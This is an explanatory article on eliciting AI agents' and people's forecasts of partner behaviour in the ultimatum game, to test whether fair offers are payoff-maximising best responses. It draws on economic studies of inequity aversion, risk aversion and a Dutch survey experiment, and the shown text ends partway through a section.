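# Eliciting AI agents' beliefs about their partners to test whether fair offers are best responses

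## Why ask an agent what it expects its partner to do?

Belief elicitation means asking a decision-maker to state what it expects to happen, usually as a probability. Economists use it with human subjects to separate what people want from what they think others will do, since both affect their choices. Researchers have begun to ask the same questions of AI systems that bargain or play games with a partner. The answers can help explain why such a system makes a fair offer when it could have made a smaller one.

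### The ultimatum game

The usual setting is the ultimatum game, which the economists Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum, say 100 euros, with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares; otherwise both get nothing or, in some versions, very little. A responder who rejects an offer of 20 euros gives up that money to deprive the proposer of 80. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) therefore describes rejection as a form of costly punishment.

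*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that human proposers typically offer 40 to 50% of the sum, and that about half of human responders reject offers below 20%. If both players cared only about money, and the proposer knew it, the proposer would instead offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would accept it.

The first researchers to see such results took the even split as a sign that people care about fairness, but a selfish proposer who fears rejection may also offer half. Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, call the two kinds of fairness "true" and "strategic". Strategic fairness means making a fair offer because a lower one would probably be rejected. True fairness, more commonly called intrinsic fairness, means making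 a fair offer because one values the fair outcome or the fair act itself.

Their first experiment found both kinds among 108 first-year students at Maastricht University. Every student played proposer and had 100 chips to divide, each worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder. Half the students learned that the responder knew about this difference. The other half learned that the responder did not, so they could offer 50 chips, appear fair, and keep two thirds of the money. A questionnaire had already sorted the students into "proselfs", who put their own outcome first, and "prosocials", who favour equal and jointly large outcomes. The two groups offered informed responders almost the same number of chips, an average of 58 from proselfs and 59 from prosocials. Proselfs offered uninformed responders an average of only 43. Prosocials offered them 56, which was not a statistically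 significant difference from the 59 they offered informed responders.

### What choices cannot reveal

Economists call this ambiguity an identification problem. A choice depends on both preferences and expectations, and many different pairs of the two produce the same choice, so someone who sees only the choices cannot recover both. The analyst has to assume one of them or measure it. The economist Charles Manski raised the problem for games of this type in *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games* (2002), and *Measuring Expectations* (2004) works through it for the ultimatum game.

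Suppose two proposers, with numbers from Manski's example, each have 100 euros to divide with a responder. One of them, Ann, cares only about her own money. She thinks a quarter of responders would accept 20 euros, two thirds would accept 40, and all would accept 50. An offer of 20 would leave her 80 euros a quarter of the time, or 20 on average. An offer of 40 would leave her 40 on average, and an even split would leave her 50, so she offers 50.

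Ben cares equally about his own payoff and the responder's. He thinks half of responders would accept an offer of zero, three quarters would accept 25 euros, and all would accept 50. He offers 50, even though he estimates that offering 25 would earn him about 56 euros on average, more than an even split would.

An observer sees two identical offers. Manski's full example has six types of proposer, combining two kinds of preference with three kinds of expectation, and four of the six offer exactly half:

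| What the proposer expects | Offer if the proposer cares only about own payoff | Offer if the proposer cares equally about both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Half of responders accept 0, all accept 50 | 25 | 50 (Ben) |
| Nobody accepts 0, all accept 50 | 50 (Ann) | 50 |
| Nobody accepts 0, acceptance is certain only at 100 | 50 | 67 |

Economists have mostly dealt with this problem by assuming that people's expectations are objectively correct, then inferring preferences from their choices. Manski finds this assumption hard to believe, because people trying to learn how others behave are as short of data as economists are. It can also badly mislead the analyst. If real responders are as easy-going as Ben thinks, an analyst who assumes Ann knows this will see her pass up six euros and conclude that she is fair-minded, when she is only pessimistic. Manski had found the same kind of error in research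 on schooling. If young people ignore their own ability when they forecast what education will earn them, an economist who assumes otherwise may conclude that they don't care about earnings.

His remedy is to ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) applied this to the ultimatum game. They asked proposers from a Dutch household panel how many people in 100 would accept each possible offer.

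Castillo, Cross and Freer reply to Manski that, in a family of simple bargaining games, mild restrictions on beliefs and preferences make proposers' choices testable without any data on beliefs. This is useful for checking whether people choose rationally, but less useful for identifying their motives, since Ann and Ben are both perfectly rational and both offer 50.

### How a language model plays

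A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It becomes an agent when somebody sets it up to take actions as well as answer questions. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) lists financial transactions, setting prices and negotiating deals among the tasks such agents are taking on.

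To make a model play the ultimatum game, researchers write the rules into a prompt and treat the reply as a move. In a typical set-up, Lu and colleagues used a system prompt (standing instructions) to tell GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, that it was taking part in a decision-making experiment with another participant. In a user prompt, they gave the payoffs, in points with a hypothetical value of 50 cents each, and asked the model for its decisions and for what it believed the other participant would do. As proposer, it could choose only between an equal and an unequal split. Replies had to follow a fixed template of at most 20 characters, so GPT-4o could not reason in writing first. The researchers discarded the 3.2% of replies that broke the format.

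Lu and colleagues ran 50 sessions of 18 scenarios, covering three games with six sets of payoffs each. They sent each scenario to the model as a separate call, so nothing carried over from one game to the next. Repetition is necessary because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the sum from 2 to 10 and ran every configuration 100 times at a temperature of 1. Unlike answers from a hundred people, a hundred runs of one model show only how much that model's answers to one wording vary.

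Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, calculated the average offer directly from the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible number. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose internal workings can be inspected, and their main game was the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse the offer. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% of the money on average, compared with about 28% for human dictators. Describing the model as "a selfish decision maker" in the prompt reduced its average to 22.1%.

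Fear of rejection cannot explain why this model gives in a game where offers cannot be rejected, but that does not show the model is intrinsically fair. Zhang and colleagues point out that generous behaviour does not reveal what produces it, and that a model may have learned a general pattern for social decisions or may only be responding to cues in one particular setting. A language model could split evenly out of habit, because that is the usual answer to a familiar kind of puzzle, rather than out of strategic or intrinsic fairness.

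### Why the motive matters to the person relying on the agent

A firm might have an agent negotiate with its suppliers. In trials, the agent always offers an even division of the gains, and every supplier is free to walk away. If the agent's fairness is strategic, it will last only as long as that freedom does. A lower offer becomes more profitable when a supplier would lose too much by refusing because it has no other customer, or can't tell that it should refuse because it doesn't know what the deal is worth. The same was true for the proselfs in Maastricht.

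The trials would have wrongly reassured a firm that wants to treat its suppliers decently. A firm that wants the best price has to worry instead that its agent is intrinsically fair and will keep paying half to partners who would have settled for much less. Neither firm can tell from the trial offers which kind of agent it has. Where practical, it should also test the agent against powerless partners. But a trial can cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, and knowing the agent's motive would help to predict what it will do in others.

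### Three things called a belief

Asking an agent what it expects assumes that it has expectations. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, and researchers use the word "belief" in at least three different senses.

A *stated belief*, or forecast, is the probability an agent reports when asked. It is easy to collect, even from models whose makers keep the internals secret. But the number may be just another piece of text. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it may have no connection with any decision the model makes.

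Other researchers infer beliefs from what the agent does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden number that underlies many of a model's responses. They give a model 16 questions and decisions about the same case, such as a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, and check whether a single inferred number predicts the responses they left out when inferring it. If it does, it is useful to call that number a "belief". *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) makes a similar but weaker claim. It reconstructs a model's priorities from its choices and compares them with the priorities the model gives when asked.

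This approach runs into Manski's problem again when applied to fair offers. An offer of 50 implies a fear of rejection only if the proposer wants money, and the test is meant to find out what the proposer wants. Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify any specific assumption about what a language model values. Smolin and Wilder avoid such assumptions in some of their prompts by telling the model its goal, for example by stating how much worse one kind of mistake is than another. A test of fairness cannot do this, because an instruction to maximise earnings would replace the motive being tested.

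An *internal belief* is an estimate that researchers decode from a model's internal activity, regardless of what the model says. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) recorded this activity just before a model chose its move in a game. They then trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to use the recording to predict information hidden from the player, such as an opponent's card. The probe's prediction is the internal belief. They stress that, under this definition, the model may not use the information when it acts.

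Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, make the same distinction between information that is present in a model and information that governs its behaviour. They split a decision into a belief, a preference, and a mechanism that turns the two into an action, and any of these can go wrong. Probes are also limited in practice because they need access to the model's internals and correct answers to train on. A probe trained on how responders actually behave would find the best information about responders that the model contains, which may not be the expectation behind the model's offer.

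### The test in outline

The three-step test starts from what the agent says it expects its partner to do, so it works without assuming the agent's motive in advance and without access to its internals.

1. Ask the agent how likely its partner is to accept each possible offer.
2. Work out which offer would earn the agent the most on average if that forecast were right. This is its payoff-maximising offer, the best response of an agent that cares only about its own earnings.
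3. Compare the payoff-maximising offer with the offer the agent actually made.

Ann offered 50 euros, which would maximise her payoff if her forecast were right, so self-interest is enough to explain her offer. Ben also offered 50, but his forecast makes 25 the payoff-maximising offer, so the other 25 euros need another explanation. The forecasts don't have to be accurate for this comparison to work, since Ann's offer is strategic even if she is quite wrong about responders.

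If Ben had shared Ann's view of responders, he would still have offered 50, as the middle row of the table shows, and the test would have found nothing unusual about him. So when an offer is the best response to the agent's forecast, self-interest could explain it, but the agent may also have a taste for fairness. An offer that differs from the best response is stronger evidence, in this case against pure self-interest, provided that the agent acted on the forecast it stated and could work out its own best response.

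## How is a best response worked out from a stated forecast?

The payoff-maximising offers for Ann and Ben came from a calculation that works for any proposer who has stated a forecast. Let S be the sum, x the offer, and q(x) the proposer's stated probability that the responder will accept x. These probabilities, one for each possible offer, make up the proposer's believed acceptance curve. Acceptance leaves the proposer with S − x and rejection leaves it with nothing, so its expected payoff, or average earnings if the forecast is right, is

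π(x) = (S − x) × q(x)

*Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, by Castillo, Cross and Freer, treats an offer as a lottery that yields either the proposed division or nothing, with the probabilities given by the proposer's own belief about whether the offer will be accepted. A larger offer usually raises the probability of acceptance but always leaves the proposer a smaller share if it is accepted.

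Let m be the payoff-maximising offer, where π(x) is highest. The excess offer is x − m. The payoff forgone is π(m) − π(x), the expected earnings the proposer gives up by offering x instead of m. Ben's excess offer was 25 euros, and it cost him about 6 euros on average.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, similarly define a "selfish offer" as a best response to beliefs that may be wrong. Game theorists more often look for an equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to what the other actually does. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe avoid this approach because it requires everyone's beliefs to be correct, the game has many equilibria, and none of them includes a rejected offer, although real responders often reject offers.

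### Two agents that both offer half

Suppose two agents, A and B, each have 100 euros to divide and can offer 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50. A expects responders to be demanding, while B expects them to accept almost anything.

| Offer | A's stated acceptance | A's expected payoff | B's stated acceptance | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.70 | 63 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 24 | 0.85 | **68** |
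| 30 | 0.60 | 42 | 0.95 | 66.5 |
| 40 | 0.85 | **51** | 0.98 | 58.8 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 49 | 0.99 | 49.5 |

A's payoff-maximising offer is 40 and B's is 20. If both agents offer 50, A has an excess offer of 10 and gives up 2 euros, or 4% of what it could expect to earn. B has an excess offer of 30 and gives up 18.50 euros, or 27%.

A simple way to score agents is the hit rate, the share of offers that exactly equal the payoff-maximising offer. Both of these offers count as misses, which hides most of the difference between them. A's offer is worth only slightly less than the best one, so a small change in A's forecast would make it a hit. If A had forecast a 0.81 chance that 40 euros would be accepted, instead of 0.85, that offer would have been worth 48.60 euros, and 50 would have been the best choice. For B's offer to be a hit, B would have to lower its forecasts for all four smaller offers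 by at least 15 percentage points each.

Missing the best offer often costs the proposer little because expected payoffs tend to be flat near their maximum. Each extra euro offered costs the proposer a euro if the responder accepts, but makes acceptance more likely. At the best offer on a smooth curve, these two effects cancel out, so a small step in either direction barely changes the expected payoff. Larger steps cost disproportionately more. Raising B's offer from 20 to 30 euros lowers the expected payoff by only 1.50 euros, while the next two increases of 10 euros lower it by 7.70 and 9.30.

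The hit rate also depends on how many offers are available. An agent choosing at random would hit one time in five here, and one time in two with only two options. An agent that always offers half, without thinking about responders, would have a perfect hit rate if its forecasts happened to be pessimistic enough.

Researchers should therefore report the payoff forgone alongside the hit rate. Fudenberg and Levine (1997), in *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, did this for human play in several games and found average losses of $0.03 to $0.64 per player, with stakes between $2 and $30. When the loss is small, the choice is weak evidence against self-interest. It does not prove that the player is selfish, since a fair-minded player can also act on its preference for fairness without giving up much when the options' payoffs differ little.

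### Why each forecast needs its own calculation

The best offer has to be found separately for each agent, because the best offer on an averaged forecast can be wrong for some of them. Averaging A's and B's curves, for example, gives acceptance probabilities of 0.40, 0.575, 0.775, 0.915 and 0.985. The best offer on this pooled curve is 40, with an expected payoff of 54.90. That is also A's best offer, but B's is 20, and B would lose 9.20 in expected payoff by offering 40.

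If both agents offer 50, the pooled curve gives an excess offer of 10 and a loss of 5.65, but the true averages are 20 and 10.25. When all agents make the same offer, pooling cannot overstate the average loss, because no single offer can do better on average than each agent's best offer for its own forecast.

When the offers differ, pooling can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose A offers 40 and B offers 20, and each offer maximises that agent's expected payoff. Their average offer is 30, which is 10 below the best offer on the pooled curve. An analyst who had only the averages would wrongly conclude that these agents were offering too little to maximise their payoffs.

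The same problem arises when one language model's forecast changes between repeated runs. The safe order is to find the best response in each run, compare it with that run's offer, and only then average across runs. Bellemare and colleagues found a related problem in their Dutch data. A model that assumed every proposer expected responders' actual acceptance rates predicted offers less well than a model that used proposers' own forecasts.

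### The break-even probability

The calculation is shorter in experiments that give the proposer only two options. Van Leeuwen, Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, gave 136 people at Tilburg University six versions of such a game, and Lu and colleagues reused the payoffs with GPT-4o. An equal split takes effect automatically and pays each player R. An unequal split pays the proposer T if the responder accepts, and pays each player a low amount L if the responder rejects. If the responder accepts with probability q, the unequal split earns the proposer qT + (1 − q)L on average.

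The break-even probability is the value of q at which this equals R. Subtracting L from both sides leaves q(T − L) = R − L, so

break-even probability = (R − L) / (T − L)

The numerator is what the proposer would lose by trying the unequal split and failing, and the denominator is the difference between its payoffs from success and failure. A proposer that cares only about its expected payoff should choose the unequal split whenever its stated probability is above the fraction.

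In all six games R is 50 points and L is 10. The break-even probability is 0.80 when the unequal split would give the proposer 60 points, but 0.53 when it would give 85, since the proposer has more to gain. A forecast of 60% therefore favours the equal split in the first game and the unequal split in the last.

This design needs only one forecast for each game, but it can't measure how far an offer is from the best one. The payoff forgone still varies with the forecast. In the game with a top payoff of 80, a proposer that chooses the equal split gives up 16 points if it puts the probability of acceptance at 0.80, but only 2 points if it puts it at 0.60.

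### Risk aversion as a rival explanation

In an expected-payoff calculation, a coin flip for 100 euros is worth the same as a certain 50 euros. A risk-averse agent would give up the coin flip for a smaller certain amount. Such an agent has a selfish reason to make generous offers, because they are safer.

Economists represent risk aversion with a utility function in which each extra euro adds less than the one before, commonly the square root. An agent with this utility values the coin flip at 25 euros. As a proposer, it would maximise q(x) × √(S − x). For A, an offer of 40 is then worth 6.58 and an offer of 50 is worth 6.93, so the even split becomes its best response. B's best response rises only from 20 to 30, which is worth 7.95, compared with 7.00 for the even split. This much risk aversion can therefore explain A's offer of 50 but not B's.

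More extreme risk aversion could in principle explain B's offer too. The square root is one of a family of functions that raise a payoff to the power 1 − r, where r measures risk aversion. A risk-neutral agent has an r of 0, and the square root corresponds to an r of 0.5. A offers half if r is above about 0.22, the level at which an agent would swap the coin flip for 41 euros. B offers half only if r is above about 0.94, the level at which an agent would swap the coin flip for a small fraction of a cent.

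Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe build risk aversion into their definition of the selfish offer, so A's even split could be selfish by their definition and still be an excess offer by the simpler one. But some offers make no sense for a self-interested proposer, whatever its attitude to risk. If an agent thinks responders are less likely to accept 50 than 40, offering 50 instead of 40 gives it a lower chance of a smaller share. Castillo and colleagues rely on a similar principle, that people prefer a higher chance of a better outcome, so they don't have to assume that proposers maximise expected utility.

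A researcher can test for risk aversion directly by removing the partner. When A chooses between offering 40 and 50, it is choosing between an 85% chance of 60 euros and a 98% chance of 50. If A still prefers the safer gamble when a random device decides the outcome and nobody else receives money, risk aversion can explain its offer without any concern for the partner.

### Adding a taste for fairness

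To estimate how much an agent values fairness, the analyst needs a formula for fairness as well as for money. The best-known one comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). They model inequity aversion, a preference that counts unequal payoffs as a cost:

utility = own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead)

The weight α is the utility a player loses for each euro they are behind the other player, and β is the utility they lose for each euro they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that β is at least zero and less than 1. They consider β = 1 very implausible because a person would then throw away a euro just to reduce their lead by a euro.

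A proposer that offers no more than half is never behind, and a rejection leaves both players with nothing, so only β affects its choice. Its expected utility is

q(x) × [(S − x) − β(S − 2x)]

Giving away one more euro costs the proposer a euro but narrows the gap between the players by two euros, which is worth 2β to the proposer. If β is above 0.5, giving is worthwhile even when the responder is certain to accept less, so the proposer offers half regardless of its forecast. If β is below 0.5, the offer depends on how likely the proposer thinks the responder is to accept each amount.

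The other weight, α, determines which offers a responder rejects. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is 20% of the sum when α is one third.

For a risk-neutral Agent A, 50 is the best offer if β is above about 0.12. Agent B offers 20 if β is below about 0.12, 30 if it is between 0.12 and 0.42, 40 if it is between 0.42 and 0.47, and 50 only if it is above 0.47. With the forecasts, we can therefore tell that the same even split implies a much stronger taste for fairness in B than in A.

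In the two-option game, a taste for fairness raises the break-even probability. If the responder receives P from an accepted unequal split, the formula becomes (R − L) / (T − L − β(T − P)). Risk aversion also raises it, as these values for the six games show:

| Unequal split (proposer / responder) | Cares only about expected payoff | Risk-averse (square root), selfish | Risk-neutral, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
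| 60 / 40 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 65 / 35 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 85 / 15 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Suppose an agent thinks the 80/20 split has a 0.65 chance of being accepted, and chooses the equal split. A proposer that cared only about its expected payoff would have chosen differently, but a selfish, risk-averse proposer and a fair-minded, risk-neutral one would both have chosen the equal split.

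This confusion can change estimates substantially. When van Leeuwen and colleagues modelled 109 of their subjects as one representative, risk-neutral person, they estimated β at 0.25. When they allowed for risk aversion, the model fitted the choices better and the estimate fell to 0.03, which means almost no dislike of being ahead. They also measured each subject's attitude to risk with a choice between lotteries, but these measurements had almost no correlation (0.07) with the levels of risk aversion that best fitted the same subjects' choices in the games. A lottery task may therefore be a poor guide to how a person or an AI agent treats risk when bargaining.

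Inequity aversion is also only one kind of concern for fairness. Van Leeuwen and colleagues add a "Kantian" motive, which gives weight to what would happen if both players followed the same strategy and were equally likely to have either role. In their six ultimatum games, two players who always propose the equal split would receive 100 points between them. Two who propose the unequal split and accept it would also receive 100, so a risk-neutral Kantian who would accept the unequal split has no moral reason to avoid proposing it. Two who propose the unequal split but reject it would receive only 20. An analyst who omits this motive may mistake it for inequity aversion or overlook it.

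### Estimating the weights from noisy choices

Real agents don't always choose the option with the highest utility, so one surprising offer should not settle what an agent values. A standard way to allow for mistakes is the logit model, in which better options are more likely but not certain:

probability of choosing x = exp(U(x)/λ) / sum of exp(U(y)/λ) over all available offers y

U is expected utility and λ is the amount of noise. The agent almost always picks the best option when λ is close to zero, and picks almost at random when λ is very large. The more expected utility a mistake loses, the less often the agent makes it.

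Suppose λ is 5 euros and A and B care only about money, so β is zero. A would offer half 36% of the time, because an even split costs it so little, and B would do so about 1% of the time. If both instead had a β of 0.5, A would offer half 77% of the time and B 35%. Raising β from zero to 0.5 therefore makes an even split about twice as likely from A and about 32 times as likely from B.

The analyst estimates β and λ by applying this comparison to many decisions at once. The analyst enters each stated forecast into the utility function, calculates how likely the observed offer was for given values of β and λ, and multiplies these likelihoods across decisions. The best estimates are the values that maximize this product. Van Leeuwen and colleagues used this method on their human subjects and included responders' choices so that they could also estimate α. Lu and colleagues later applied the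 same model to GPT-4o.

Bellemare and colleagues used a more elaborate version because they doubted that proposers acted on exactly the forecasts they stated. They assumed that each stated probability was a hidden "true" probability plus reporting error, and estimated beliefs and preferences together. This also let them allow for a link between beliefs and preferences. If optimistic proposers tend to have different preferences from pessimistic ones, comparing the two groups' offers will mix the effect of beliefs with the effect of preferences.

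No statistical method can estimate β precisely from choices that never vary. If an agent offers half in every game, a β of 0.6 and a β of 0.9 fit its offers equally well, so the data give only a lower limit on β. Lu and colleagues warn of this kind of problem with GPT-4o, whose choices varied little. They treat their estimates as a compact description of its behaviour and say it may be applying a fixed rule.

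### What a match or a mismatch shows

An agent that values fairness can also make the payoff-maximising offer, as Ben would have done with Ann's forecast. How much a match reveals about the agent's taste for fairness depends on the size of the offer. If a risk-neutral B offers 20, its β must be below about 0.12, because a stronger taste for fairness would have led it to offer at least 30. A match at 50 sets no such limit. If all the agents in a study expect harsh responders, every offer could therefore match the payoff-maximising one without showing whether the agents value fairness.

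A match also can't show that an agent is indifferent to its partner's payoff. In Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model, a spiteful person, who hates earning less than the other player, makes the same offer as a purely selfish one. They differ only as responders, because the spiteful person rejects low offers.

An offer below the payoff-maximising one is harder to explain, because the usual motives, fairness and risk aversion, both push offers up towards half as long as the agent expects larger offers to be safer. The agent may have made a mistake, or it may enjoy being ahead, which corresponds to a negative β. When van Leeuwen and colleagues divided their subjects into two types, they estimated a negative β for one type, about 37% of the sample.

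An excess offer shows that something beyond expected payoff influenced the choice, which could be fairness, risk aversion, error or a fixed rule. Random error should produce offers both above and below the best one, mostly ones that cost B little. With the noise level used above, a selfish B would offer 10 euros about 16% of the time, far more often than it would offer 50. If B repeatedly offers 50, random error is a poor explanation, although B could still be making the same calculation mistake each time.

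A fixed rule is harder to tell from strong inequity aversion, because an agent that always splits sums evenly and an agent with a β above 0.5 will both offer half, whatever they expect responders to do. To separate them, a researcher has to make an even split give unequal payoffs, for instance by using the Maastricht chips that were worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder. An agent following the rule would still offer 50 of the 100 chips, while one with a β above two thirds would offer about 67 to make the payoffs equal.

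## Do people's fair offers match their own forecasts of rejection?

Economists have asked people these questions, and the results give a standard for judging AI agents. A mismatch between an agent's offer and its forecast would mean little if most people showed the same mismatch.

### Ten euros and eight possible offers

The most thorough test took place in the Netherlands in March 2004. Bellemare and colleagues contacted 1,410 members of an internet panel that represents the Dutch population, and 1,263 completed the experiment. The analysis covers 377 proposers and 335 responders in the ultimatum game, and 260 people who divided money in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Participants were aged 18 to 89, whereas most experiments of this kind use students.

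Each pair had 1,000 points to divide, worth 10 euros. The proposer could offer 0, 150, 300, 450, 550, 700, 850 or 1,000 points. The researchers left out the equal split so that every proposer had to offer either more or less than half. They used the strategy method, which means they asked each responder in advance what they would do for every possible offer. The responder's answer for the proposer's actual offer then decided what both received.

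Proposers gave their forecasts after making their offers, so the questions could not influence the offers. The researchers asked 195 proposers how many people out of 100 would accept each offer, and asked the other 182 how many would reject it. They did not pay for accuracy, because earlier studies had found that payment made no significant difference.

The table below compares the proposers' offers with the responders' answers and the proposers' forecasts. The forecasts are the researchers' statistical estimates for a typical member of their model's reference group (women under 35 with little education, a low income and no job), but background made no significant difference to beliefs. The numbers in brackets are the proposer's expected payoffs in points, given each acceptance rate, with the highest in bold.

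| Offer | Proposers who chose it | Actual acceptance | Forecast, corrected for wording | Forecast when asked about acceptance | Forecast when asked about rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% (50) | 10.7% (107) | 0% (0) | 26.7% (267) |
| 150 | 0.5% | 15% (128) | 31.1% (264) | 17.1% (145) | 45.1% (**383**) |
| 300 | 4.2% | 32% (224) | 41.9% (293) | 30.9% (216) | 52.9% (370) |
| 450 | 39.3% | 93% (**512**) | 54.3% (**299**) | 51.4% (**283**) | 57.2% (315) |
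| 550 | 53.1% | 91% (410) | 58.8% (265) | 55.3% (249) | 62.3% (280) |
| 700 | 1.3% | 68% (204) | 49.0% (147) | 36.0% (108) | 62.0% (186) |
| 850 | 0% | 58% (87) | 44.0% (66) | 30.9% (46) | 57.1% (86) |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 55% (0) | 33.9% (0) | 22.1% (0) | 45.7% (0) |

Proposers overestimated how often responders would accept low offers and greatly underestimated how often they would accept nearly equal ones. They correctly predicted that some responders would reject offers of more than half the money.

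These errors weaken the selfish case for a fair offer. Given how responders behaved, an offer of 450 earned more than twice as much on average as an offer of 300. Under the typical corrected forecast, 450 still has the highest expected payoff, but it beats 300 by only 6 points.

Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the 53% who offered 550. Under the typical forecast, raising the offer from 450 to 550 increases the chance of acceptance by less than 5 percentage points, and the proposer keeps 100 fewer points if the responder accepts. The expected payoff falls by 34 points, or 11%. Even a proposer whose risk aversion follows the square-root formula would prefer to offer 450.

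However, individual proposers' forecasts differed widely. *Actions and Beliefs* (2005), an earlier version of the paper, reports that forecasts for an offer of 450 ranged across the whole scale and were centred near 50%. For some proposers, 550 may have been the best offer given their own forecasts.

### How the wording can reverse the result

Proposers asked how many people would accept an offer expected fewer acceptances than those asked how many would reject it. The two wordings should have produced the same forecasts, because anyone who doesn't accept an offer rejects it. The difference was large for very low and very high offers and small for offers of 450 and 550.

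The wording of the forecast question is enough to change the outcome of the test. Given the typical forecast, the payoff-maximising offer is 450 when proposers are asked about acceptance and 150 when they are asked about rejection. A proposer who offered 450 would therefore have no excess offer under the first wording and an excess offer of 300 points under the second.

Bellemare and colleagues suspect that proposers give losses more weight than gains. A responder's loss from rejecting 150 points may seem larger to the proposer than the gain from accepting them, so proposers would consider rejection less likely when asked about rejection than when asked about acceptance.

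To correct for the wording, they assume that proposers' true beliefs lie midway between the two sets of answers, since the forecasts alone cannot show where they lie. The test is sensitive to this assumption. If true beliefs were only a tenth of the way from the midpoint towards the answers about rejection, the payoff-maximising offer would drop from 450 to 300.

### Similar offers for different reasons

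The researchers used their joint model of beliefs and preferences to find out why people made fair offers. The model extends Fehr and Schmidt's formula so that the dislike of inequality can grow faster or slower as the gap widens. They then used the fitted model to simulate four groups of men without paid work, who were either under 35 or over 54 and had either high or low education.

All four groups mostly offered 450 or 550 in the simulated ultimatum game. In the simulated dictator game, the young, educated men gave the least. Bellemare and colleagues conclude that young, educated proposers made fair offers strategically, because they thought lower offers were more likely to be rejected. Older and less educated proposers did so because they disliked inequality, though age made more difference than education.

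*Actions and Beliefs* reports a similar simulation with a somewhat simpler model. In it, a woman under 25 with a university degree, who is neither working nor keeping house, has a 36.3% chance of giving nothing in the dictator game and a 20.8% chance of giving 450. In the ultimatum game, where she expects only 12.2% of responders to accept an offer of nothing, her chances of making those offers are 2.1% and 49.1%. If she were over 64 instead, her chance of giving nothing in the dictator game would be about 11%.

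These figures are model predictions for types of people, and the sample included few people of some types. Only about 3% of participants, some 40 people across all the roles, were under 25. The figures for a typical student therefore depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how age and education affect preferences.

Responders' answers are more direct evidence of the difference between age groups. 87% of responders under 35 would accept an offer of all 1,000 points, but only 31% of those over 54 would. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder who turns down 1,000 points because the proposer would get nothing must have a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt considered very implausible.

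Some of these responders might not have refused if they had actually received such generous offers. Hardly any proposer offered more than 550, so a responder could refuse higher offers on principle with little risk of losing money. Bellemare and colleagues cite video experiments in which some people rejected generous offers partly because they thought such offers unlikely. If that happened here, the model's estimate of how much older people dislike being ahead may be too high.

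The researchers also found a link between beliefs and preferences, but its direction is uncertain. The 2008 paper concludes that optimistic proposers minded being behind less than pessimistic ones did, while the 2005 version concluded the opposite.

### What goes wrong when the analyst assumes accurate forecasts

The researchers' other model assumed that every proposer knew the actual acceptance rates. According to the supplement to the 2008 paper, it predicted that 39.2% of proposers would offer 450 points and 50.6% would offer 550, close to the real shares of 39.3% and 53.1%. It was less accurate for people under 35, predicting that 12.3% of them would offer 150 points when only 1.5% did.

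The dictator game was a harder test because the researchers had not fitted either model to its data. They used the preferences they had estimated with each model from the ultimatum game to predict what dictators would give.

| Amount given by dictators | Actual share | Predicted using stated forecasts | Predicted assuming accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| 450 | 51.1% | 44.2% | 2.0% |
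| 550 | 25.0% | 31.1% | 28.5% |

The model that assumed accurate forecasts matched the ultimatum offers but gave wrong estimates of the motives behind them. One likely reason is that a proposer who knows that only 5% of responders accept an offer of nothing will avoid making it, however they feel about keeping everything. Ultimatum offers then reveal little about that feeling, so estimates of it can be inaccurate. For example, the model's average estimates in the supplement imply that proposers dislike being 1,000 points ahead less than being 700 points ahead. The stated forecasts gave low offers a better chance of acceptance, so proposers who avoided those offers revealed more about their preferences.

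Data from a game in which offers can't be refused can partly make up for missing forecasts. In the 2005 version, the researchers included the dictators' choices when fitting both models, and both then described those choices about equally well. But the model that assumed accurate forecasts still predicted the ultimatum offers less well than the other model.

Analysts could make the same mistake with AI agents. If they don't have an agent's forecasts, they might use the rates at which people accept offers instead. Even if a model using those rates fit the agent's offers well, the agent's own forecasts could still be different.

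### Offers below the believed minimum

In *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game* (2015), a study at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, 34 student proposers each played five rounds. In each round, they had 50 shekels (about $14) to divide with a randomly chosen partner. After every offer, they stated the smallest amount they thought the responder would accept. The researchers paid participants for one randomly chosen round but not for accurate beliefs.

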